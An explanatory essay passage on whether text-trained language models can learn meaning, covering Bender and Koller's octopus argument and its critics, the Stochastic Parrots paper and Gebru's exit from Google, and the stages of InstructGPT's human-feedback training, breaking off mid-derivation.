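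Bender responded, in a reply Michael quotes, that it doesn't much matter whether the octopus could fool A, and that the story is meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. If that is right, GPT-3's advice about bears does not refute the argument, and a reader's feeling that the octopus would fail does not support it.

However, the paper predicts that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". It argues that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without understanding can only memorise. GPT-3 is evidence against that, because it could add numbers even though hardly any of the sums were in its training data. The prediction is also very hard to refute, because a model that passes one test might still fail a more sensitive one.

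### Code without its outputs

The octopus has to learn a language and also reason about emergencies, so Bender and Koller add a narrower case. They describe a hypothetical language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. The model gets no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. Somebody then gives it a program and asks for the output. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the model doesn't have to guess a speaker's state of mind.

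In a companion example, the model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and say the unfairness is the point, because the training data leaves out whatever enables someone who knows Java to run Java code.

### The argument in steps

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
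2. The training data of a language model contains only forms.
3. Nothing in the forms themselves supplies the link to what lies outside language.
4. Therefore a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand.

The argument depends on premise 3, because a clever enough learner might otherwise work out the link from the text, as a codebreaker does. If the premise is true, neither the amount of text nor the design of the network makes a difference.

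Researchers disagree about this conclusion. In the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason to think that foundation models could never understand language, and no assurance that they could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

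### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject premise 1. They object that the octopus test assumes words get their meaning from what they refer to. Nobody can point at justice, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms mean something. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to one sort of object. People would accept a piece of clear glass, or a radio tag inside the envelope, as a stamp because they know that a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered.

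On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to others, here payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned those relations has learned part of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as another part, which matters for some words but not others.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning covers intents about justice or an imaginary machine, as well as those about physical objects. But if relations among concepts make up much of meaning, then text contains plenty of evidence about it, and the octopus has learned a good deal about what words mean.

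Bender and Koller had already rejected the idea that meaning is just a relation between words and some further structure that could be derived from words, because it ignores that people use language to convey intents. They accept that networks capture which words are similar in meaning, but call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's internal states have conceptual roles and cause its output, and that this is already one kind of intent. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning. Researchers can test that with experiments on the models' internal states, but not by defining terms.

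*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the disagreement to an older one. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a term's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, which is roughly how the term presents that thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they named two different things. If meaning is reference alone, a text-only model's representations are meaningless unless they acquire reference indirectly, but they may have some meaning if meaning includes sense.

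*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) goes further and argues that the objection about form and meaning relies on criteria from contestable theories. Borchmann prefers the view of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, a model only needs to master the connections between "justice" and "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words to use it correctly. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human-like understanding, which leaves Bender and Koller's question unanswered. Mańczak also conceded that definitions have to stop at words whose meaning we take as given, and Bender and Koller would ask where those words get their meaning.

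Much of this dispute is over whether to call what the octopus has learned "meaning". Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus doesn't know things such as what a coconut looks like, and Bender and Koller agree that it has learned patterns in how words are used together.

### Is the training data only form?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the idea that a model receives bare strings. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing about anybody. But when Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend, he says something false about the mathematician Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Everything Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel better, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano because it reached him through a chain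 of speakers that goes back to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen take this position, called externalism, from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. It explains how people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. The text in a training set has the same kind of history, so a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even though the model has no access to that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does. Luke belongs to a community of speakers, but it is unclear whether a language model does, or whether it has even a minimal intention to use words as others do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that meaningful text can come even from n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word by counting which short sequences occur in a collection of text. If they are right, meaningful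 output is no sign that a system understands anything.

Externalism does not refute most of Bender and Koller's conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they ask only whether a model's words refer to things in the world, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether the model can learn how words relate to the world. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the octopus does not know what to load into the catapult.

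Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, objects more broadly that "form without meaning" misdescribes the training text, because millions of people with bodies and social positions wrote it, and it records how they see the world and argue about it. But Bender and Koller also describe text as a projection of people's intents. Both sides therefore think that meaning leaves traces in text, and the remaining question is whether a learner can recover that meaning from them.

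### Can a learner get the link from text?

Piantadosi and Hill think text alone can give meaning, at least in part. Astronomers could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused those movements. Similarly, human concepts caused the text, so a learner might infer something about those concepts from it.

Real Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. A line such as `assert square(4) == 16` puts part of the program's behaviour into the text. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that the developer must first equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which gives the learner something beyond form.

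That seems doubtful for a next-token predictor. Programmers mostly write tests that pass, so a model lowers its loss by giving "16" a high probability after `assert square(4) ==`, without being told what a test is. The Java example is also easier than the coconut example, because a program's output is often text.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how far such evidence could go by imagining an ideal learner that can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must give each expression a representation, and these representations must determine which expressions are equal in any given context.

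This is possible if an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple sums. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, using the oracle to compare each with the target, until it finds one that is equal. It then uses that string's position in the order as the target's representation, so "2+6" and "5+3" get the same number.

Learning meaning this way can be impossible when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small Python programs that print whether a number n is less than a hidden number M. Suppose the learner asks whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True" for every n up to 1,000, and the oracle always answers yes. M could still be infinite, so that the two never differ, or it could be 1,001, so that they differ once n reaches 1,001. The same problem remains however many larger numbers the learner asks about,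 so no finite set of questions can tell the languages apart.

Merrill and colleagues see this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, and they expect natural language to be harder still, though they say they prove nothing about it. But their standard allows no mistakes, however large the context. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions will find M or show that it is out of range. Without that limit, a person who could ask only these questions couldn't determine M either. The theorem rules out perfect learning from one kind of evidence, but gives little reason to doubt that a model could learn what most ordinary programs do.

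Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, gives a newer thought experiment about natural language. She asks the audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand, with every picture and every word of another language removed. You have unlimited time and good food, but nobody to talk to, and you have to work out whether you could learn Thai. You might look for the Thai translation of a book you know well, but that brings in knowledge from outside the library. Bender argues that only strategies that bring in outside knowledge work.

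*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, suggests other ways the octopus might work out what the messages mean. It might notice that they change with daylight or the tides, and a preference for simple theories would rule out most of the endless possible interpretations. The materials acknowledge that using the tides is a kind of cheating, because the octopus then shares part of A and B's world. A preference for simple theories is fair, but it can't by itself give the octopus any experience of coconuts.

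By 2018, some systems could translate after training on separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. To keep the conclusion, one would have to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But the same could be said of any other task that turns text into text, and then no success at such a task could count against the argument.

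Taken strictly, premise 3 is probably true. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before modern chemistry, people there would have written the same things about it as people here wrote about water, so nobody could tell from the texts alone which liquid a writer meant. But people on Earth couldn't have identified the composition either, and they surely understood the word "water". So even if a text-only learner can't tell which liquid is meant, that doesn't show that it understands nothing.

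The gap for colours may be small too. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which a text-only model had learned much of how colours relate to one another. In another experiment, a few examples linking words to things outside the text were enough for models to match their own structure to the real one.

### Models that have had more than text

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They say their argument doesn't apply to a model trained further on reading-comprehension data, because people have marked in that data how one piece of text bears on another. Such a model "might learn some aspects of meaning". They are less sure about cues such as the "TL;DR:" that got summaries out of GPT-2. They write that, depending on one's perspective, the cue either adds a signal beyond form or lets a model find summaries without understanding them.

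Instruction tuning falls somewhere near these cases, since its data is still text but somebody has selected each response as a good answer.

Human ratings go further beyond plain text. Bender and Koller list conversations annotated for success among the kinds of data that could supply grounding, because the annotations show which uses of language worked. RLHF trains on similar data. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this training can give a model the missing connection to the world. When raters reward true statements, the model's success depends on what is true, not only on which word is likely to come next. They consider it less clear that models without this training can refer to things in the world, although they think examples in a prompt may have some of the same effect.

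What the octopus can learn from ratings depends heavily on whether raters check its answers or only read them. In the catapult example, A would probably have given "Cool idea, great job!" a high score, and the octopus would have learned nothing about catapults from the score. If she had built the machine by following the octopus's advice and then rated the result, her rating would have given it some information about ropes and coconuts.

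Training on photographs with captions removes premise 2 more plainly, since it supplies the pairing that the example with the jumping dogs left out. Bender and Koller call this kind of research exciting and accept that a learner could pick up more facets of meaning this way. Their own evidence about children suggests that the pairing may not be enough. Dutch children didn't learn German from watching German television, although television pairs speech with pictures. Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. But children are not trained on billions of captions, so machines may not fail in the same way.

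Bender has kept applying the argument to chatbots. In the slides for her 2023 lecture on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had finetuned with human feedback, she wrote that language models "are trained with just form". That is at least incomplete by Bender and Koller's own account of what counts as more than form. Her 2026 lecture restates the argument for "GPT-3 et al" and puts more emphasis on conversation as a joint activity in which each person keeps track of what the other has in mind. A chatbot might be unable to do this, however many ratings and photographs went into its training. But that is a claim about what the finished system can do in a conversation, and the four steps of the 2020 argument don't establish it.

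## The Stochastic Parrots paper of 2021

Bender and Koller asked what a machine could learn from text alone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", asked a more practical question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" It argued that the race to build larger models was already doing harm and would do more. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on the paper, led Google's AI ethics team together. The sentence about parrots appears in the sixth of eight sections, as part of an explanation of why readers would mistake machine-generated text for a person's words.

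The models had grown quickly. Google's BERT had 340 million weights in 2019 and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, another Google model, had 1.57 trillion weights in 2021 and learned from 745 gigabytes.

In their background section, Bender and colleagues mistakenly describe prompting as retraining. They write that language models can be "retrained on very small datasets" to summarise or answer questions, and give few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot learning as examples. Researchers did retrain BERT, but prompting GPT-3 changes no weights. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about harm, and the correct description would have helped their case more. GPT-3 could answer questions without the extra training that Bender and Koller had excluded from their argument, so it was closer to the pure text predictor their argument was about.

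### What size costs, and who pays

The first objection is environmental. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate includes an automated search for the best network design. Training BERT once, without such a search, took about as much energy as a flight across America. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a sympathetic summary for the magazine Science for the People, Sánchez García and Gasser give 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a large language model. They don't mention the search, which makes ordinary training look much more polluting than the BERT figure does.

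Using the same kind of search to raise an English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU points, on a scale of 100, cost about $150,000 in computing. Few universities can afford that for such a small gain, which limits who can do the research.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" focuses most on who benefits from large language models and who is harmed by them. It asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. It calls on researchers to report energy use and to treat efficiency as a result worth publishing. It also notes that running a widely used model may take more energy in the long run than training it, so the paper's training figures are an incomplete guide to the total.

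### Training data too large to describe

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web leaves out some people's views, and they describe the stages at which this happens. Young people and people in rich countries are online more. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Harassment keeps some people off the large platforms, and the smaller sites they move to have fewer incoming links, so a web crawler is less likely to find them.

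Filtering narrows the training data further. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's training data. The dataset used to train Switch-C excluded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but also pages by and for LGBTQ people that use a word such as "twink". Nobody had measured what else the filters removed.

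The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they seem because GPT-2 learned from the pages Reddit users linked to, not from their posts. Young men had a large influence on which pages were included, but other people wrote most of them. The case for biased output is stronger because researchers had tested the models directly. For example, BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive text from a harmless prompt.

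The paper is doubtful about most of the available remedies. Audits can reveal a bias only if the auditor already knows which groups to ask about, and software that scores text for toxicity tends to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. A model also preserves the attitudes of the year its developers collected the data, a problem the paper calls "value-lock". Retraining often enough to keep up would cost too much. The paper says finetuning might help if someone chose the new text carefully and then checked that the model had adopted the newer way of speaking. It considers finetuning here as a way to correct outdated attitudes, not to make a model follow instructions.

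"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers set a budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as it covers. Developers who gather more text than anyone can describe build up "documentation debt", and may never be able to catch up on the missing documentation. The rule is strict enough that anyone who had followed it in 2020 would probably not have built GPT-3.

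### Tests a model can pass without understanding

Bender and colleagues sampled papers from three language-technology conferences since 2018 and found that about 26% cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well BERT and similar models did on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues thought the effort was largely misdirected because it took time away from methods that try to capture meaning and methods that work with small, well-chosen datasets in languages other than English.

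"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states flatly that no language understanding takes place when language models take tests designed to measure it. One of its two reasons is experimental. Test questions often contain accidental clues, such as a word that appears more often in right answers. By removing the clues, researchers had shown that some systems relied on them. This is good evidence about those systems and tests, but it can't show that a different model passes a different test in the same way.

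The general claim therefore depends on the other reason, that the training data contains only form, so the models have no access to meaning. "Stochastic Parrots" takes this reason from Bender and Koller, restates it in a few lines, and adds no new argument for it.

The section also draws on the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who said that one option for people who use language models is to give up on theoretical insight and treat the model as "just some convenient technology". Most people who want a translation or a summary would happily accept that. The complaint about cheating on tests is aimed at researchers who hope to learn how to build a machine that understands, and a model can do everything its users ask without helping those researchers learn this.

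### The parrot passage

The passage begins with an example from the extremism researchers McGuffie and Newhouse. GPT-3 had continued their prompt with questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, including a biography of its leader, Dmitry Utkin. The biography lists a year of birth, a seat in parliament, and commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia. It stays on topic and reads as if someone had researched it, but it refers to "open sources" without naming any.

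Bender and colleagues call this text "seemingly coherent" because they attribute its apparent coherence to how people read. People make sense of language by thinking about who produced it. Two people in conversation know that they share some knowledge, and each tries to get something across while keeping track of what the other has in mind. Readers do much the same with a writer they have never met, forming a partial picture of the person and using it to fill in what the words leave out. They apply the same habits to a machine's output, so a reader will sense an author behind the biography of Utkin whether or not there is one.

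"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a language model isn't trying to communicate anything when it produces text, and that the text draws on no picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the model is unable to do so. On this view, the model means nothing by its text, so a reader's sense of having grasped an implied message is an illusion. The paper therefore calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning".

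The part of the argument about readers is well supported and doesn't depend on the octopus thought experiment. It gives a good reason not to treat fluent output as evidence of a mind. But readers also fill in the gaps in human writing, where there is a mind, so the fact that they do this with a model's output isn't evidence that the model lacks one.

What the 2021 passage says about the machine goes further than Bender and Koller's claim about learning meaning. It adds that the text draws on no model of the world or of the reader, and it supports these claims and the one about communicative intent with a single sentence about the training data. That sentence best supports the claim about intent, since a network that has only predicted text has never tried to tell anybody anything. It gives weaker support to the claims about the world and the reader. Forums are full of people sharing thoughts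 with one another, even if the model only gets the transcript, and a system might predict the next reply better if it kept some track of what the thread is about and what the last person already knows. Researchers can examine a particular network's internal workings to see whether it does this, but the passage cites no such research.

The paper's definition of a stochastic parrot is also loose. A model that gives "Lima" a probability of 83% after a well-worded question is not choosing "haphazardly", as the definition puts it. Whether a model only recombines sequences it has observed depends on how long a sequence has to be. People do the same if single words count. But GPT-3 mostly did not recombine observed sequences if a sequence has to be a whole sum, since hardly any of the addition problems it was tested on were in its training data.

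### The footnote about accountability

By 2021 researchers could steer a model's output towards a style or topic by building the model into a larger system. In footnote 22, Bender and colleagues deny that this steering supplies the missing communicative intent, even though somebody has decided what the text should be about. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced".

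This is the closest the paper comes to today's chatbots, which developers steer by finetuning. Accountability is an odd test of intent, though. If an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers about refunds, it becomes accountable for the chatbot's answers. By this test, the answers would then seem to carry communicative intent, although nobody has changed the model. An anonymous liar, on the other hand, intends to communicate something but is accountable to no one. Accountability is therefore a poor guide to what goes on inside a speaker or a machine, though it is a much better guide to whether someone who acts on a false statement has anybody to complain to.

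Bender (2024) returned to the subject in a set of lecture slides. She says that people who assert something are on record as having said it, and that if it turns out to be false, they were either lying or misinformed. She then asks who or what is accountable for a machine's utterances. She also asks which devices can recognise a user's communicative intent. According to her, a "No parking" sign and ChatGPT cannot, while a calculator can to a limited extent because its user wants only the value of an expression.

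The comparison does not clearly favor the calculator. Someone who types "12 × 12" into ChatGPT and gets 144 also gets what they wanted. Bender may mean that engineers deliberately built one interpretation into the calculator, but OpenAI also deliberately finetuned ChatGPT to treat typed requests as instructions to carry out.

### From fluent text to harm

Bender and colleagues immediately follow their definition of a stochastic parrot with a list of risks. They write that these risks arise because people are ready to take fluent text as the words of somebody who is accountable for it.

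Some of the risks arise even when nobody intends harm. A model that has learned from biased text will produce more of it, perhaps describing a woman's account of sexism as a "tantrum". That text may reinforce the stereotype for some readers and hurt others, and the next model may learn from it. If the model helps to sort job applications or rank search results, the people it disadvantages may never find out.

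Other risks come from people who don't care whether the text is true. They can fill a message board with posts from invented supporters, so that a potential recruit to an extremist group feels surrounded by like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist.

The most concrete example is a mistranslation from 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. This time a person did have something to say, but the translation attributed a different message to him. The case predates the large models the paper is about, and it involved a very short phrase. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises the concern that longer and more fluent translations will contain fewer of the clumsy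 passages that alert readers to errors.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes one risk that does not depend on coherent text. People can prompt a large model to reproduce personal information from its training data, which is closer to parroting in the everyday sense than any of the paper's other examples. Larger models are more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

Almost none of these harms depend on the claim that the models have no access to meaning. A biased description of a woman hurts her whether or not the system that produced it understood the word "tantrum", and a propagandist would find a machine that did understand more useful. The argument requires only that the text looks as if somebody stands behind it when nobody does, and that readers can't easily tell. Someone who thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about meaning can therefore accept nearly everything in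 the section on harm. For the same reason, the harms that have since occurred do not show that Bender and Koller were right.

### What the authors recommended

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends planning. It says that before building anything, developers should weigh the costs, choose data suited to the task and write down who might use the system and who might suffer from its mistakes. It also recommends the "pre-mortem", a business exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Finally, it urges researchers to spend less effort on winning benchmarks and more on finding out how a model arrives at its answers.

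"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers what would be lost if the field stopped making models bigger. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. The paper argues that there are other ways to improve speech recognition, and that the largest models were generally too slow for live captions anyway. If large models did prove essential, society would have to limit the harm from "LMs used as stochastic parrots" while still using large models for speech recognition. The paper asks whether developers could watermark generated text so that people could detect it, and whether regulation could help.

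None of this is a plan for giving a model understanding or getting it to do what a user asks. The paper warns against making machines that pass for people, and calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". A more helpful chatbot with a more human tone would worry the authors more, because its readers would even more easily imagine a person behind the text.

### How Gebru left Google

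Seven people worked on the paper, according to Bender's later slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). The published version names four, including Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether". Judging by the timing, the other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are missing because of a dispute at Google.

The authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. Google then asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She refused to do either unless they discussed it further. In an email to Megan Kacholia, a vice president, she wrote that unless Google explained its request and dealt with her other concerns, she would plan to leave after a transition period and they could "work on a last date". The next day, December 2, Google emailed her that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru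 said Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account. According to the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*, he said that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He wrote that Gebru had offered to resign unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. By his account, Google declined and accepted her resignation.

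The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree on whether offering to leave on a date yet to be settled counts as resigning. Gebru had proposed a transition and got her answer within a day, so "accepting" seems too favorable a description of what Google did. Many employees protested, believing that the company wanted to censor her criticism. Sánchez García and Gasser note that the conference accepted the paper nine days after her departure, and that Google fired Mitchell two months later. The acceptance is evidence against Dean's remark about the paper's quality, although a company may reasonably have a different standard from a conference. The dispute made the paper famous before its publication in March 2021.

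### How the phrase spread

ChatGPT brought the phrase to a much larger public. On December 4, 2022, four days after its release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", as Language Hat's *linguist vs chatbots* records. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the tweet as an attempt to weaken a description that threatened OpenAI's claims for its product. The joke still has a point, because if producing words one after another by probability is enough to make something a stochastic parrot, someone has to explain why people are not parrots too.

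In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender says that when people hear or read a language they know, they always take in the form together with some idea of what the speaker meant, while a language model has only the form. This repeats the conclusion of the 2020 paper, so it won't persuade anyone who rejected it then. But Altman's tweet is not a counterargument, because it doesn't show that people work the way language models do.

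The American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". By the time the interview came out, the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and companies and products had taken the name. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes an account of how people often credited the phrase to male researchers who hadn't written the paper. It had become shorthand for the claim that chatbots understand nothing, and people who used it rarely mentioned the paper's concerns about energy costs, undocumented data and missing accountability.

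### How Bender explains it now

Bender has some regrets about using the bird in the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *Unsafe AI for Education* she says that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor, since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. She also dislikes seeing the phrase used as an insult. In her view, saying that a language model has no inner life is just a description, but saying it of a person is dehumanising.

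Her interviewers objected that chatbots produce sentences nobody has written before. Bender replied that "stochastic" means the output is random but follows a probability distribution, so the model parrots its data without repeating it word for word. That answers people who take "stochastic parrot" to mean copying, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a new sentence, sum or poem no longer counts against it.

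Bender recalls that the authors felt they were "on thin ice" in warning about text with no speaker behind it, because they doubted that people would want much of it. In late 2020 most language models were parts of larger systems. In speech recognition, for instance, one program suggested several possible transcriptions and the language model ranked them by how likely they were as English, so what the text conveyed still came from the speaker. The authors were wrong about the demand, which made their warning far more relevant. Bender says they also missed the use of other people's writing without permission and the exploitation of workers who label data. In March 2023, when the listed authors met to look back at the paper, DAIR (the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google) wrote in *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) that many of the harms the paper had warned of had already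 occurred.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, wrote in *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) that many of the harms the 2021 paper had warned of had already occurred.

On June 30, 2026, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published an interview with Bender about the phrase. According to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026), she said it was never a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text. This is narrower than the famous sentence, which describes language models regardless of how they are used. But the 2021 paper also contains the narrower sense. Its remark about keeping models for speech recognition while limiting their use "as stochastic parrots" only makes sense if the same model can be a stochastic parrot in some uses but not others.

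Bender made a stronger claim in a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She is right if she means that pretraining rewards likely text rather than true text. But chance doesn't explain how often models answer correctly. Even GPT-3 got most three-digit additions right, and random guessing would almost never produce the right sum.

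Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article applies the old description to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which she says are "only manipulating linguistic form". All three were finetuned after pretraining, and Bender knows this, because she cites RLHF as an example of the hidden and undervalued human labour behind AI. In that passage she doesn't discuss what a model could learn from the ratings, a possibility she and Koller had left open in 2020.

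## InstructGPT: finetuning on demonstrations and human preferences

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 finetuned with human feedback, became the default model for OpenAI's customers in January 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why GPT-3 needed this finetuning. They call its language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They say that making a model bigger does not in itself remove this objective mismatch.

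Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because one such request could well follow another on a random web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

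Ouyang and colleagues list three kinds of unintended behaviour: making up facts, producing biased or toxic text, and not following instructions. They cite the Stochastic Parrots paper among their sources for these and share its concern about harm, but do not take up its claim about meaning. As a remedy, Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, while OpenAI trained the existing GPT-3 further.

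### Stage one: demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues call labelers. In the first stage, the labelers wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on these replies with the usual next-token loss. This stage is called supervised finetuning, or SFT.

The labelers also had to write most of the prompts, 11,295 out of 12,725, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. They had learned to word their requests as text to continue. Once OpenAI had an early model that accepted instructions, it could collect prompts from the people trying that model.

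One of the labelers' prompts defines "serendipity" and then says "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 continued with three more exercises, each with a new and mostly wrong definition, such as "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have." This is a reasonable prediction of how a vocabulary worksheet continues. The labeler's demonstration was "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Finetuning on this pair raises the probability of each token in that sentence, given the prompt. Finetuning on thousands of other pairs as well makes the model more likely, in general, to reply to a prompt than to add another exercise.

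The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, which is normally a reason to stop. But people's ratings of its replies continued to improve, so predicting good answers better was not quite the same as giving better answers.

### Stage two: a model of what people prefer

Writing good replies is slow, and a demonstration gives no information about how bad the alternatives are. In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare per prompt.

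OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a new final layer. Instead of probabilities for the next token, it produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y. For each pair of replies, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer the first reply. The loss is small when the model gives the preferred reply a much higher score, and large when it gets the order wrong.

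Suppose the labeler preferred a reply that uses "serendipity" in a sentence to one that adds another exercise, and the reward model gives them invented scores of 1.0 and −0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the labeler's choice a probability of 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the preferred reply's score relative to the other's.

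Only differences between scores matter here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The researchers shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Stage three: reinforcement learning

In the third stage, the model writes replies and the reward model scores them, without any labelers. The PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps, so that replies with better scores than expected become more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and collected 256,000 replies, about eight per prompt.

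All of these prompts came from customers, so the serendipity prompt was not among them, but a customer's request for a sentence using a new word would go through the same steps. The model might write a sentence on one attempt and a further exercise on another. The sentence would get a higher score, making the model more likely to write a sentence next time.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three terms:

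objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(pretraining text)]

E stands for an average, and π for the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. π_RL is the model in training, and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The first term is the reward.

The term with β is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences, so a model trained to maximize its score without the penalty may produce odd replies that score well but that no labeler would like. Suppose a reply has 30 tokens and training has doubled the probability of each one. The reply is then 2^30 times as likely as before, a ratio whose natural logarithm is 20.8. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty 0.42, so a reply with a score of 1.0 would count as 0.58.

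Without the last term, the best possible solution has a simple form:

π_RL(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

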